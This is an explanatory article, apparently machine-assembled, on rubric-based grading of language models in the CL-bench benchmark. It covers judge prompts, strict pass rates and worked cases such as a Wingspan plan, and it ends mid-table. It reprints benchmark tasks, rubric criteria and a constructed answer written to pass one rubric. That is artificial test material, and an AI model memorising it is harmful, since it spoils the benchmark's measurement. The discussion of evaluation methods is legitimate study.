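# Rubric-based grading of language-model answers on procedural tasks: how strict formatting and reporting requirements can fail correct reasoning

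## Rubric grading and procedural tasks: how the scoring works

Rubric-based grading means marking an answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria for one task. The answer either meets or fails each criterion. The method comes from education, and since about 2023 researchers have applied it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Because people mark slowly and a test may produce thousands of answers, the marker is usually a second language model, called the judge.

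In a procedural task, the model must follow given rules or steps in order while tracking a state that changes along the way. Examples include diagnosing a faulty machine from its manual and planning four turns of a board game in which every action uses up some resource. The rules may be in the user's request, in a long document that comes with it, or in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the request.

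A rubric for such a task often mixes two kinds of criteria. Some concern content: is the move legal, is the sum right? Others are formal, and concern how the answer presents or reports its content, for instance its length, its layout, or whether it lists the remaining resources after each step. Some tests then apply a strict rule under which one unmet criterion fails the whole task. Under that rule a correct plan in the wrong number of sentences scores the same as a plan that breaks the game's rules. (Whether it ought to is a harder question than it looks, since some people who ask for a format really do need it.)

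### Why an answer key is not enough

A program can grade an arithmetic answer by comparing it with the correct number. Plans are harder to grade because more than one can be correct. In a game, for example, different sequences of legal moves can lead to the same position, and an answer key with only one sequence would fail the others. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who built the benchmark CL-bench, give this as a reason for using rubrics, along with the difficulty of writing fixed rules to verify the benchmark's answers. An answer key with only the final outcome would pass answers that reached it by faulty reasoning, a problem that *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubric methods by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), discusses under the name "spurious reasoning".

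The older alternative to a key was to have a person or a judge read the whole answer and give it one score based on an overall impression. Chen and colleagues object that such scores offer little insight into why a model succeeded or failed, which is what someone trying to improve the model wants to know.

IFEval, which Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, avoids subjective judgment by testing only instructions that a short program can verify, such as a minimum word count. The program checks nothing else, so a nonsensical answer passes if it is long enough. Dou and colleagues describe how later benchmarks moved on to more complex constraints and combinations of them. Rubric grading keeps the separate yes-or-no checks but gives them to a judge that can understand the answer, so a rubric can include "the plan never spends more coins than the player has" as well as "the answer has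 five sentences".

Chen and colleagues call criteria of this kind atomic, meaning that the grader decides only whether each one is met, not to what degree. An analytic rubric, in their terms, scores several dimensions of quality separately. They also distinguish output-level rubrics, which apply to the final response, from process-level rubrics, which apply to the intermediate steps of reasoning. CL-bench uses atomic criteria at the output level, and grading at that level matters a good deal for procedural tasks.

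### From expert to verdict in CL-bench

In February 2026, Dou and colleagues at Tencent's Hunyuan team and Fudan University released CL-bench to test context learning, their term for a model's ability to pick up new knowledge from the text it is given and then use it. Domain experts wrote the contexts, which include rulebooks, product manuals and sets of experimental data, using content a model was unlikely to have seen in training. Some experts invented the content (a legal system for a fictional country, for example), others altered real material, and others drew on obscure or very recent sources. To check that the tasks depended on the contexts, Dou and colleagues removed the context from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model and the best performer in their tests, solved 0.9% of these tasks without it.

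The experts then wrote an average of 3.8 tasks for each context. About half of the tasks belong to sequences in which later tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones. The experts wrote the rubrics last, using detailed criteria that can be answered only "yes" or "no". One criterion requires the response to give the production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens* as $447 million net or $533 million gross, and cites the source document for the figures. The criteria cover factual and computational accuracy, sound judgment, correct procedure, completeness and compliance with format. A context, with its tasks and rubrics, took about 20 hours of expert work.

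The finished benchmark has 500 contexts, 1,899 tasks and 31,607 criteria, an average of 16.6 per task. Of the tasks, 471 are procedural. Their rubrics are the longest of the four categories, with 20.1 criteria on average and 59 at most.

In one procedural task from the paper, the model is given the documentation for a fictional drone fleet, SkyNet Logistics. The system prompt requires it to refuse unsafe requests and offer a compliant alternative using only documented functions. The user wants drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and insists on skipping the safety checks with `force_launch_override()`, a function that does not exist. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it, but its alternative workflow left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and never filled in the drone's number or the destination. The response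 met two of the four criteria and scored zero.

Few people would dispute that zero, since the documentation is meant to prevent drones from launching without clearance. GPT-5.1's plan for the board game Wingspan also scored zero because of its form, although Dou and colleagues present its game logic as sound.

### What the judge does

GPT-5.1 is also the judge. Dou and colleagues cast it as a rigorous grading teacher and tell it at the outset that the score is 1 if the answer perfectly satisfies every requirement and 0 otherwise. The instructions then run as follows:

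1. List every explicit requirement in the rubric, including format, content, quantity and order. Identify implicit requirements too, such as language style or logical structure. Turn each into a specific test of the type "must include X" or "must not exceed Y".
2. Check the answer against each requirement in turn, and ask whether it satisfies the requirement fully.
3. Review the marking itself: no requirement missing, no leniency, a rationale that agrees with the score, and judgments that rest on facts and not on speculation.
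4. Return a written rationale, a "yes" or "no" for every criterion, and the overall score.

The scoring rule is simple enough to write as a product. Let *v* be 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 for one that it does not. For a task with *n* criteria,

task score = *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₙ

A single zero makes the product zero. The benchmark's headline figure is the fraction of tasks that score 1, which Dou and colleagues call the solving rate and which is more generally called the strict pass rate. An empty answer scores 0, according to an early version of the benchmark's code page, Tencent Hunyuan's *CL-bench*.

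The judge's template includes only the rubric and the answer, not the system prompt, the context or the user's request. So the judge cannot look up what the drone manual says about airspace; it can only compare the answer with what the expert wrote about the manual. Each criterion therefore has to spell out what it requires. "The response should follow the format in the handbook" would be useless, because the judge never sees the handbook. The judge also cannot notice when a criterion contains a formatting or reporting requirement that the expert made up and the model could not have known about.

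The first step in the list is a bit odd, because Dou and colleagues give the judge explicit yes-or-no criteria but also tell it to look for implicit ones, such as style. Taken literally, this lets a judge fail an answer over something that isn't in the rubric. The instruction alone doesn't show how often that happens in practice. On a sample of 100 answers, human annotators accepted more than 90% of the judge's assessments.

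Reasoning models work through a problem in a long draft before they reply, but the current code page, Tencent Hunyuan's *CL-bench family*, specifies that the judge sees only the final answer. Suppose a model counts every coin correctly in its draft but includes only the moves in its answer. It would fail any criterion that requires the counts. An output-level rubric can check a procedure only as far as the answer shows it, so the expert has a decent reason to require restatements and running tallies.

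### Scores, early and recent

Dou and colleagues tested ten models with reasoning modes on, running each task three times. The results are from early 2026. GPT-5.1 came first, solving 23.7% of all tasks and 23.8% of procedural tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed at 21.1% and 22.6%. DeepSeek V3.2 was last overall, at 13.2%. The last column of the table averages the ten models' published scores.

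| Category | Tasks | Criteria per task | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | 663 | 16.7 | 25.3% | 17.9% |
| Rule system application | 566 | 14.6 | 23.7% | 17.3% |
| Procedural task execution | 471 | 20.1 | 23.8% | 18.5% |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | 199 | 13.7 | 18.1% | 11.7% |
| All tasks | 1,899 | 16.6 | 23.7% | 17.2% |

Procedural tasks have the most rubric criteria and the highest average score in the table, while empirical tasks have the fewest criteria and by far the lowest average. Dou and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the empirical tasks to having to find a law in data instead of applying one from a manual. Under the strict rule, each extra criterion is another chance to fail, but rubric length alone does not explain the difference in scores.

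Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also uses the strict figure as the headline metric on its *CL-bench* page, which is a severe way to summarize the results. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) reran GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort and reported results by task and by criterion. The model solved 22.55% of tasks but met 76.01% of the individual criteria. On procedural tasks, the figures were 21.06% and 75.29%. A typical failed answer therefore met many of its criteria, which the solve rate alone doesn't show.

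The same paper, from July 2026, reports the highest overall score among the recent results, 28.14%, again with GPT-5.1. Zhong and colleagues had the model list every requirement it could find in the task and its context before answering. The model then drafted an answer using the list, checked the draft against it as a hostile reviewer would, and fixed what it had missed. The model had no access to the rubric. On procedural tasks, the score rose from 21.06% to 29.15%, the largest gain in any of the four categories.

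Apart from sample lists from other tasks, everything the model used was text it already had. Nor does extra effort seem to explain the gain, because a general round of self-criticism with the same amount of computation left the score at the baseline. It looks as though GPT-5.1 was losing a fair number of tasks over demands it could have met and had simply not attended to. (One number in the comparison sits awkwardly. GraphRAG, a method that looks up relevant passages first, has 35.71% on procedural tasks, but only 14.61% on rule systems and 23.33% overall. Swings of that size look like the work of a small sample.)

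Other recent figures are thinner, and some of them are hard to compare:

- LLM Stats' *CL-bench* page, last updated in June 2026, lists a single model, MiniMax M3, at 20.5%.
- Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextGuard*, raised a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 9.64% to 13.85% by having it protect the parts of a draft that were already right while it revised the rest. They used a different judge and marked each criterion separately, so their scores do not belong in one ranking with GPT-5.1's.
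- Tencent reports "solid gains" in context learning for its own model in Tencent Hunyuan's *Hy3 preview*, and adds that it built the benchmark from its own business scenarios. Dou and colleagues took care to finalise the data after releasing the earlier HY 2.0 models, to rule out leaks. That precaution cannot cover models that came later.

A companion test, *CL-bench Life* (2026) by Dou, Shen and colleagues, applies the same all-or-nothing rule to 405 tasks about group chats, personal notes and activity logs. In April 2026, the best of ten models was GPT-5.4, with 19.3%. A later BestHub article, *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?*, gives 22.2% for GPT-5.5.

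All of these overall scores are below 30%. They come from models of late 2025 and the first half of 2026, and the strongest models of December 2026 may well do better. But a newer version does not always score higher. In the original tests, GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, while the older GPT-5.1 scored 23.7%. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 frequently violated constraints stated in the material.

### Four formal demands

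Dou and colleagues attribute about a third of GPT-5.1's failures at least partly to format errors. "Format" covers demands that have little in common, and four of them come up often in procedural tasks.

Layout is how the answer is arranged on the page, including its headings, lists, order of parts and any prescribed first line. One CL-bench system prompt, for a task about an electron in a magnetic field, requires the first line to name the model's working mode and every mathematical variable to appear in LaTeX, a typesetting notation. Such requirements can matter a lot when a program has to read the output, but they don't change the moves a human reader finds in a finished plan.

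A sentence-count requirement sets an exact number of sentences or an upper limit. Checking it is mostly mechanical, although someone still has to decide whether a numbered item without a verb counts as a sentence. The bigger problem is that it can conflict with other requirements. A plan with six actions and a report after each one is hard to fit into five sentences, so a model that must satisfy both requirements will either write very long sentences or leave something out.

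Restatement means repeating the starting state before acting on it. Suppose a player begins with five coins and two cards. An answer that opens with "you have five coins and two cards" immediately shows that the model read the position correctly. A model that skips this and goes straight to a legal first move may have read the position just as well, and the reader can often tell from the move. If the restatement gives six coins, the error is in the content rather than the form.

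Resource tracking requires the response to state a tally after each step. For example, a player with five coins spends two and has three, then earns one and has four. Of the formal requirements, this is the closest to the reasoning, because keeping the tally is part of working out whether the next move is possible. If the tally is missing, a reader can reconstruct it from the moves and may find that the plan works, but a wrong tally casts doubt on every later move that relied on it. Under a criterion such as "the response states the correct number of coins after each turn", the judge answers "no" in both cases.

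## A correct board-game plan that failed its rubric

Wingspan is a board game in which players attract birds to a wildlife preserve. One procedural task in CL-bench gives the model a Wingspan rulebook and a question from a beginner. The beginner has three bird cards in hand, three worms, no eggs, and three birds already on the board in the grassland. Playing each card takes one worm and one egg. The beginner wants to play all three cards as soon as possible and asks the model to simulate the turns.

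Under the system prompt, the model plays FrameContext, a text assistant for a group of academic researchers. FrameContext must write in plain paragraphs, with no lists, bold type or labels, and in a friendly and polite tone. Its answers must be five to seven sentences long unless the user specifically asks for something shorter or more detailed.

GPT-5.1 proposed laying three eggs on the first turn and playing one bird on each of the next three, but its answer failed the rubric. Dou and colleagues attribute the failure to "formatting compliance and completeness rather than errors in game logic". The rulebook and rubric mostly support this explanation, but one of the missed criteria has more to do with the game than it first appears to.

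### Why the plan takes four turns

Each player has a mat with five columns and three rows, one for each habitat (forest, grassland and wetland). On a turn, the player takes one of four actions: play a bird, gain food, lay eggs or draw cards. Playing a bird puts only one card on the mat, so three cards take three turns. The first of them requires an egg that the beginner doesn't have, so the beginner must use at least one earlier turn to get eggs, for a minimum of four turns.

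Bird powers can change this count. In Hargrave's *Wingspan* (2022), the rulebook for the game's Asia expansion, some birds let their owner play another bird in the same habitat, which would save a turn. The assumptions in GPT-5.1's answer exclude such powers for the birds already on the board but not for the three in hand, so its claim to have found the minimum has a small gap. The beginner mentions no powers, though, so ignoring them seems reasonable.

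Four turns are enough only if one Lay Eggs action produces all the eggs. For that action, the player puts a marker on the leftmost free slot in the grassland row and lays the number of eggs printed there. GPT-5.1 gave the number as three for a row with three birds, "on a standard player mat". The text of the Asia rulebook doesn't confirm this, because the numbers are in the picture of the mat. The rulebook's one worked example has a single bird in the row and yields two eggs, plus an optional third for a food token. The base game's rulebook, Hargrave's *Wingspan* (2023), lists two eggs for an empty row and no figure for a row with three birds.

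So the three-egg yield is plausible but unconfirmed. GPT-5.1 probably knew the number from its training, since the task supplies only text. (That is a little awkward for a benchmark meant to test learning from the context.)

The number matters at the price the beginner gave. If the three birds cost *e* eggs in total and one Lay Eggs action yields *y*, then

turns needed = 3 + *e*/*y*, with the fraction rounded up.

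With *e* = 3, a yield of three gives four turns and a yield of two gives five. Buying the missing egg with food wouldn't help, because the beginner needs every worm.

The price of one egg per card is odd, because in both rulebooks the egg cost depends on the column where the bird lands, not on the card. Column 1 is free, columns 2 and 3 cost one egg, and columns 4 and 5 cost two. Birds fill each row from the left, so the next grassland bird would cost two eggs, while the first bird in an empty forest or wetland would cost none. If those two rows are empty, as the question suggests, no placement of the three cards makes each one cost exactly one egg.

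The table applies the rulebook's prices to the possible placements. Forest and wetland are interchangeable in it, and it leaves out bird powers.

| Where the three birds go | Eggs needed | Turns if Lay Eggs yields 3 | Turns if it yields 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in the forest, one in the wetland | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | 4 | 4 |
| All three in the forest | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 | 4 |
| One in each habitat | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 | 4 | 4 |
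| Two in the forest, one in the grassland | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 4 | 5 |
| One in the forest, two in the grassland | 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 | 5 | 5 |
| All three in the grassland | No room: a row holds five birds | – | – |
| *The beginner's stated price* | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 4 | 5 |

GPT-5.1 told the beginner to play the first bird into "a legal habitat" without naming one. The plan still works for most placements, sometimes with eggs to spare, but a player who put two of the birds in the grassland would end up one egg short. The response stated its assumption that each bird requires exactly one egg, so the plan is correct for the question as the beginner posed it, though someone who followed it in a real game could get stuck.

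GPT-5.1's answer also contains a smaller error, the claim that it doesn't matter which birds hold the eggs. It can matter, because each bird card has an egg limit and a player loses any eggs beyond it.

### The eleven criteria

Dou and colleagues print the rubric's eleven criteria, numbered 0 to 10, but don't give a verdict for each one. The last column of this table comes from comparing the answer with the criteria, not from their paper.

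| No. | What the criterion requires | Where the demand comes from | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A concrete sequence, turn by turn | User's request | Yes |
| 1 | The fewest turns possible | User's request | Yes, at the stated price: four |
| 2 | All three birds played, starting from three birds in hand, three worms and no eggs | User's request | Yes |
| 3 | The single action taken on each turn | User's request for simulated turns, and the rule of one action per turn | Yes: Lay Eggs once, Play a Bird three times |
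| 4 | The starting state restated in a set form, including the cost of the cards and the three occupied slots | The rubric alone, though the facts are the user's | No |
| 5 | Five to seven sentences | System prompt, as a default | No: ten |
| 6 | No bulleted or numbered lists | System prompt | Yes: three paragraphs |
| 7 | A friendly and polite tone, for example "Of course!" at the start | System prompt for the tone, the rubric alone for the example | Disputed |
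| 8 | Each player turn counted as one turn | Rulebook | Yes |
| 9 | Where each card goes, for example which row or column | The rubric, though choosing a place is part of playing a bird | No |
| 10 | Resource levels at the end of each turn, for example eggs or worms | The rubric, though "simulate" arguably implies it | Disputed |

That makes six criteria met, three missed and two in dispute.

The answer's clearest failure is its sentence count. The system prompt lifts the default limit only when the user "specifically requests" more detail, and this user didn't, though one could argue that a request to simulate every turn is a request for detail. The criterion doesn't mention the exception, so the judge has no reason to consider it.

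Criterion 4 is stranger. It requires the answer to restate the starting position, and it gives the restatement in quotation marks, introduced by the word "exactly". GPT-5.1 mentions the three worms, the three grassland birds and the need for eggs across its first two sentences, but it never sets out the starting position. Neither the beginner nor the system prompt asks for any restatement, though that doesn't settle whether a rubric may fairly require this one.

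Criterion 9 is just another reporting requirement under the beginner's flat price, where every slot costs the same. Under the rulebook, a bird's location determines its cost, so naming the row and column lets a reader check whether the player can afford it. GPT-5.1 names neither, which leaves a gap in the plan as well as in the report.

Dou and colleagues count the disputed criteria against the model. They write that the answer "omits required opening phrasing". But the criterion requires a friendly and polite tone, and the only opening phrase in the rubric, "Of course!", is given as an example. GPT-5.1's answer is courteous and patient but rather businesslike, and it begins directly with the bottleneck. A judge could reasonably fail it for lacking warmth, but not for leaving out "Of course!".

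They also write that the answer lacks explicit resource accounting at the end of each turn. The answer lists three eggs and three worms after turn one, two of each after turn two, and one of each after turn three. On turn four, the player is to spend the "last egg and last worm". The complaint holds only if a judge requires the words "zero eggs and zero worms" at the end. That is a strict requirement, because the criterion offers a count of eggs or worms as an example of what satisfies it.

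Dou and colleagues also fault the restatement and the length, but they don't mention the missing locations, which are a clear fault. Two of the four faults they do name are doubtful. The answer still scores zero, though the disputed verdicts would change its score under a rule that gave partial credit.

The rubric is also vague about what the beginner most wanted to know. Criterion 1 requires the fewest turns possible but doesn't give the number. The judge sees neither the rulebook nor the request, so it has to work out the minimum from the starting state in criterion 4 and whatever it knows about Wingspan. No criterion states how many eggs the Lay Eggs action yields or how many each column requires. A judge who didn't know the mat might pass an answer that wrongly said the action yields two eggs and so took five turns.

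### A six-sentence answer that would pass

The eleven demands are compatible. This answer meets them all in plain prose:

> You start with 3 birds in hand, each needing 1 worm and 1 egg to play. You have 3 worms and no eggs in supply, and 3 birds already in the leftmost slots of the grassland row. On turn one, you take Lay Eggs and put 3 eggs on your grassland birds, leaving you with 3 eggs and 3 worms. On turn two, you take Play a Bird and place the first bird in column 1 of the forest, leaving 2 eggs and 2 worms. On turn three, you play the second bird in column 2, leaving 1 egg and 1 worm. On turn four, you play the third bird in column 3, leaving no eggs or worms. Four turns is the fewest possible with the requirements you gave, because you need one turn to get eggs and one to play each bird.

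The restatement in the first sentence matches criterion 4 exactly, except for the words "plus" and "also". The rest uses the beginner's price and GPT-5.1's figure of three eggs, and assumes that all three birds can live in the forest. The forest birds would need only two eggs at the rulebook's prices, so the plan would work even if the action yielded two.

GPT-5.1's ten-sentence answer was closer to passing than it looks from its length. It spent three sentences on a preface, two on each of the first two turns, one on each of the last two, and one on the conclusion. Dropping the preface saves three sentences. Putting the tally in the same sentence as the move, as the model did on turn three, saves two more. The restatement adds one, for a total of six. The answer above has about half as many words as the original.

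The shorter version omits GPT-5.1's assumptions about bird powers and egg costs, which are useful to a beginner, especially since the question's egg cost differs from the rulebook's. But the system prompt allows seven sentences, so the spare sentence could explain that the first bird in an empty row normally costs no egg and that some birds have powers that change the plan. That answer would be better than either of the others and would still pass.

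### A correct angle with a reason missing

The Wingspan plan is one of 16 cases that Dou and colleagues selected for close discussion. Hand-picked cases can't show how common such failures are, but two of the others help illustrate their variety.

The first is the electron task, in the empirical category. The user gives the model a table of times and positions for an electron spiralling through a magnetic field and asks for its angle of entry to three significant figures.

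The electron's path is a helix: it moves steadily along the field while circling around it. The entry angle *θ* is the angle between its initial velocity and the field, so

tan *θ* = *v*⊥ / *v*∥,

where *v*∥ is the speed along the field and *v*⊥ is the speed across it. GPT-5.2 took the field to lie along the *z*-axis. It then estimated the initial velocity by dividing the first change in each coordinate by the first time step, 1.43 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds:

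- along *x*, about 4.54 × 10⁶ m/s
- along *y*, about 5.71 × 10⁴ m/s
- along *z*, about 8.91 × 10⁶ m/s

The first two combine to give *v*⊥ ≈ 4.54 × 10⁶ m/s, since the *y* part is negligible. The ratio is therefore about 0.509 and the angle is 27.0°, which matches the rubric.

Only two of the thirteen criteria concern that final figure, one for its value and one for its rounding. Most of the others require the working, down to each velocity component, and one rules out giving only the number. Dou and colleagues fault GPT-5.2 for not explaining why it took the field to lie along the *z*-axis and for not stating the units of the position columns. They describe both as "violations of scientific communication norms and rubric expectations", which makes the two faults sound more alike than they are.

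The answer depends on the choice of axis. If the field lay along the *x*-axis, the same velocities would give an angle of 63.0°. The data support the *z*-axis, because *z* grows by the same amount at every step, while *x* and *y* swing out and return almost to zero. The system prompt required a brief rationale for the values and forms the model derived, and one sentence would have been enough here. GPT-5.2 put the assumption under a heading for the rationale but gave none. A reader can't tell from the answer whether the model noticed the pattern in the data or just picked the usual textbook axis.

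The angle depends on a ratio of two speeds, so it is 27.0° whatever unit the positions are in, provided that all three columns use the same one. GPT-5.2 wrote the time step in seconds and the speeds in metres per second, which implies that it read the positions as metres. It did not state this explicitly. Doing so is good practice in a lab report, but the user asked only for an angle, and the parts of the system prompt that Dou and colleagues print do not require it.

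### An accurate history in the wrong layout

In the other case, a student in an after-school drama club wants to use the play *Vortigern and Rowena* for dialogue practice. The student pastes in Act I and asks what the model can say about the play, which characters speak in the act, and which appear without speaking. The system prompt describes a friendly adviser to arts students. The adviser writes in full sentences and paragraphs and uses lists or tables only if the user specifically requests them.

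Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, correctly identified the play as a 1796 forgery by William Henry Ireland, who tried to pass it off as a lost work of Shakespeare. It explained why the archaic blank verse would be good practice. It then listed the characters under two headings, speaking and non-speaking, with a separate entry for each character or group.

Dou and colleagues fault the answer's layout and its spelling of one name. The rubric lists twelve speaking characters and five silent characters or groups. Kimi K2 found all seventeen and correctly sorted them into speaking and silent, but it wrote "Catagrius" for Catagrinus, a nobleman with no lines.

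The layout breaks a clear instruction. The printed entries have no bullets or numbers, so a lenient judge might hesitate, but most readers would call them a list because each starts on a new line with a name and a dash, and several aren't full sentences. The student asked for two sets of names, which isn't quite a request for a list. The model's choice is still understandable, since someone handing out parts would probably find seventeen names easier to use in a list than in a paragraph. The rule came from whoever set up the adviser, and the student may never have seen it.

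The spelling mistake is harder to classify. The criterion lists the silent characters by name and requires the response to identify them. If it is meant to check that the model noticed who has no lines, Kimi K2 passes, because "Catagrius" could not mean any other character in the script. Dou and colleagues refer to "exact character names" and treat the criterion as a check that the model copied the names correctly, which Kimi K2 fails. But neither the criterion nor the student's question requires exact spelling.

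## Writing the rubric: which formal requirements to include

The arguments over "Catagrius" and "Of course!" both stem from how the rubric was written. For each formal requirement, the rubric writer has to decide where it comes from, what it is for and how to word it, preferably in that order, because careful wording doesn't fix a requirement that the model had no way of knowing about.

### Where the demand comes from

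A formal requirement can come from the user's request, the system prompt, the supplied documents or the rubric writer's own idea of a good answer. The Wingspan rubric draws on all four, and its requirement to restate the starting position in a set form came only from the writer. The model can read the first three sources, so a criterion based on one of them can be traced to text the model was given.

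It isn't always clear which requirements belong in a rubric, because requests imply things they don't state. For *RubricBench*, a test of how well models judge with rubrics, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told annotators to derive every criterion from what the instruction states or implies. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes whether or not the user mentions them. The annotators wrote without seeing any answers, so they couldn't build a criterion around one response. Two of them worked on each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria that had consensus. This guards reasonably well against personal taste, since it is hard to blame a model for missing a requirement that a second expert didn't think of when reading the same prompt.

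Rubric writers also leave out requirements that are in the prompt. In one CL-bench task, which Dou and colleagues print with its rubric, a law student wants two possible timetables. The system prompt requires a short title on each timetable and, if the model has no class times, a note that the plan depends on classes not clashing. None of the seven criteria checks for either. One criterion requires the exam date and time for every course, although neither the student's request nor the system prompt includes this requirement.

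### How many demands a model could have found

Zhong and colleagues checked whether CL-bench's demands were just its writers' arbitrary preferences. They first sorted all the criteria, 31,592 by their count. They classed a criterion as content if the verdict depends on which facts the answer states. They classed it as a specification item if, with the facts held fixed, the verdict depends on whether the answer follows a local rule about form, procedure, validation or required action.

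GPT-5.1 classified each criterion after reading the full context, and a separate program classified it by searching for cues such as "must include" and "format as". A criterion received a label only if both agreed. Of the criteria, 55.4% were specification items, 22.6% were content and 22.0% were ambiguous. Three annotators with PhD-level training checked 300 criteria and agreed with over 90% of the unambiguous labels.

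"Specification" covers much more than formal requirements. Validation checks and edge cases make up 42.9% of specification items, while prescribed structures account for 9.5%, exact phrases for 3.0%, and role, tone and style for 1.2%.

Zhong and colleagues then looked for the source of each specification item in the task or its context, and recorded what kind of evidence they found:

| Evidence in the task or context | Items | Share |
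|---|---|---|
| The requirement is stated outright | 12,531 | 71.6% |
| A checking procedure or prescribed structure implies it | 3,693 | 21.1% |
| The format of a worked example implies it | 350 | 2.0% |
| A repeated convention implies it | 140 | 0.8% |
| *All traceable items* | 16,714 | 95.5% |
| The criterion is too brief to judge | 718 | 4.1% |
| No source | 70 | 0.4% |

Three annotators repeated the exercise on 100 random items and found sources at least as often as the automated system had, though the paper doesn't give their exact rate. Only 23.3% of the items could be inferred from the user's request alone. Zhong and colleagues don't explain how they calculated that figure. They describe the other 76.7% as recoverable only from the context, but 4.5% of all items had no confirmed source anywhere, so the table supports at most about 72%.

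This is good evidence that CL-bench does not mostly test its writers' arbitrary preferences, but weaker evidence that any particular formal criterion is fair.

The first is that tracing a fact is easier than tracing a demand. Everything in the Wingspan restatement comes from the beginner's own message, but nobody asked the model to repeat it. A quick check could easily count that criterion as traceable. (Zhong and colleagues don't report how they labelled it.)

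Roughly 4,200 items count as traceable by implication. A worked example shows one acceptable layout, but whether it rules out others depends on the example, and careful readers may disagree.

The tracing also left out the ambiguous criteria, which made up more than a fifth of the total. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a summary table of anomalies with timestamps, which mixes the facts with how the answer presents them. Wingspan's tally and card placements seem similarly ambiguous, so the study may have left out many of the most disputed reporting requirements.

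The strict rule also makes rare faults matter more. The 70 criteria with no source could spoil at most 70 of the 1,899 tasks, or 3.7%. The 718 criteria that were too brief to judge could affect many more tasks.

Finally, a model may identify a requirement but miss its exact form. When Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.1 list a task's requirements in advance, the list fully covered 62.5% of specification items and partly covered another 31.9%. In their example of partial coverage, the list includes logging every gap in a sequence but omits the exact warning label.

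### What the demand is for

Whether a requirement is traceable to the prompt doesn't determine whether it is useful. In the timetable task, the requirement to list exam dates is untraceable but useful. The system prompt forbids combining courses whose exams fall within three hours of each other, and a student who can see the dates can easily check that. The right fix is to add the requirement to the prompt.

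A running tally serves the same purpose in a game. Suppose a plan involves playing three birds and ends with "you have enough eggs and worms for all of this". A beginner would have to redo the sums to check that. If the plan lists the eggs and worms left after each turn, the beginner can check one subtraction at a time and see where a mistake occurred.

An answer's exact wording can matter when a program reads it. In Zhong and colleagues' example of an event log, the context requires the label `Sequence_Gap_Warning` whenever the log skips a reserved ID. A person would understand `missing_id` just as well, but an alarm that searches for `Sequence_Gap_Warning` would not go off. Requiring an exact label in an email to a colleague would be too strict.

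The remaining reason is that a right answer can rest on unsound steps. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied this in a small model, Qwen3-4B, that they had trained on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers and nothing else. Four annotators went through its solutions to problems from four benchmarks, looking for correct answers with faulty working. They sorted 131 faults into six kinds:

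- 34 cases of ignoring a precondition, such as dividing by *x* without checking that *x* isn't zero
- 22 numerical coincidences, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4
- 21 general rules inferred from a few cases
- 21 "Miracle Steps", where the right result appears after steps that don't lead to it
- 18 unproved assumptions that happened to hold
- 15 errors that made no difference to the answer

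To investigate the source of Miracle Steps, Mang and colleagues made the model give a final answer with no working and collected its top 64 candidates. The correct answer was among them 83% of the time for problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of the time for problems with other kinds of fault. So the model could often produce the answer without deriving it. Mang and colleagues suspect that it had memorised some answers in training, but they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation.

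Larger models also reached correct answers through faulty working. The team gave leading models of 2025 a set of 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through faulty working. GPT-5 had faulty working in 4 of 29 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of 26 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. The team chose these questions because they tend to produce the fault, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary problems or newer models.

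Mang and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each training problem, and trained a grader to score whole solutions from 0 to 10 against it. A model rewarded by this grader produced 50 Miracle Steps, compared with 175 for the model rewarded on answers alone. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it found at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts for 62.6% of problems, up from 26.7%.

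For a rubric writer, this is a strong argument for asking to see the steps and checking them, but not for prescribing their wording. Mang and colleagues' rubrics accept any valid method and check whether each step follows from the last. Written steps don't prove how the model reached its answer. GPT-5.1 could have arrived at four turns first and filled in the eggs and worms afterwards, but the tally would still let a reader check the plan.

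### When nobody needs it

In the same study, errors that made no difference to the answer rose from 67 to 118 after the rubric training. Mang and colleagues attribute this to the more detailed working, which leaves more room for small slips. Longer responses were also somewhat less likely to be sound (a correlation of −0.24). Each extra reporting requirement gives a model another chance to make a mistake, and under the strict rule a plan that works can fail the grading because of a harmless slip in the report.

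An answer's form is also a poor guide to its quality. For *RubricBench*, Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of answers in which the worse one was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. A rubric full of formal checks would tend to favor the worse answer in such pairs. The instructions for rubric writers in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) warn against a mere checklist of "whether some format is used". They recommend criteria about how the parts of an answer connect, such as whether the key intermediate links support the final result.

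A rule in the system prompt may seem pointless to the rubric writer but still have a use. For example, an assistant for researchers might be told to avoid lists because whoever runs it pastes its answers into a form that can't display them. If the test is meant to measure instruction following, the rubric should include the rule, preferably labeled as a formal requirement. A rubric writer who also controls the prompt and can't think of a use for the rule should delete it from both the prompt and the rubric.

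### Nine ways to get a criterion wrong

Once a formal requirement has a source and a use, it needs wording that a judge can apply. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine ways rubrics fail in its Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT). The last column of this table gives an example of each involving a formal requirement, some from the paper and some from CL-bench.

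| Failure | What is wrong | A formal example |
|---|---|---|
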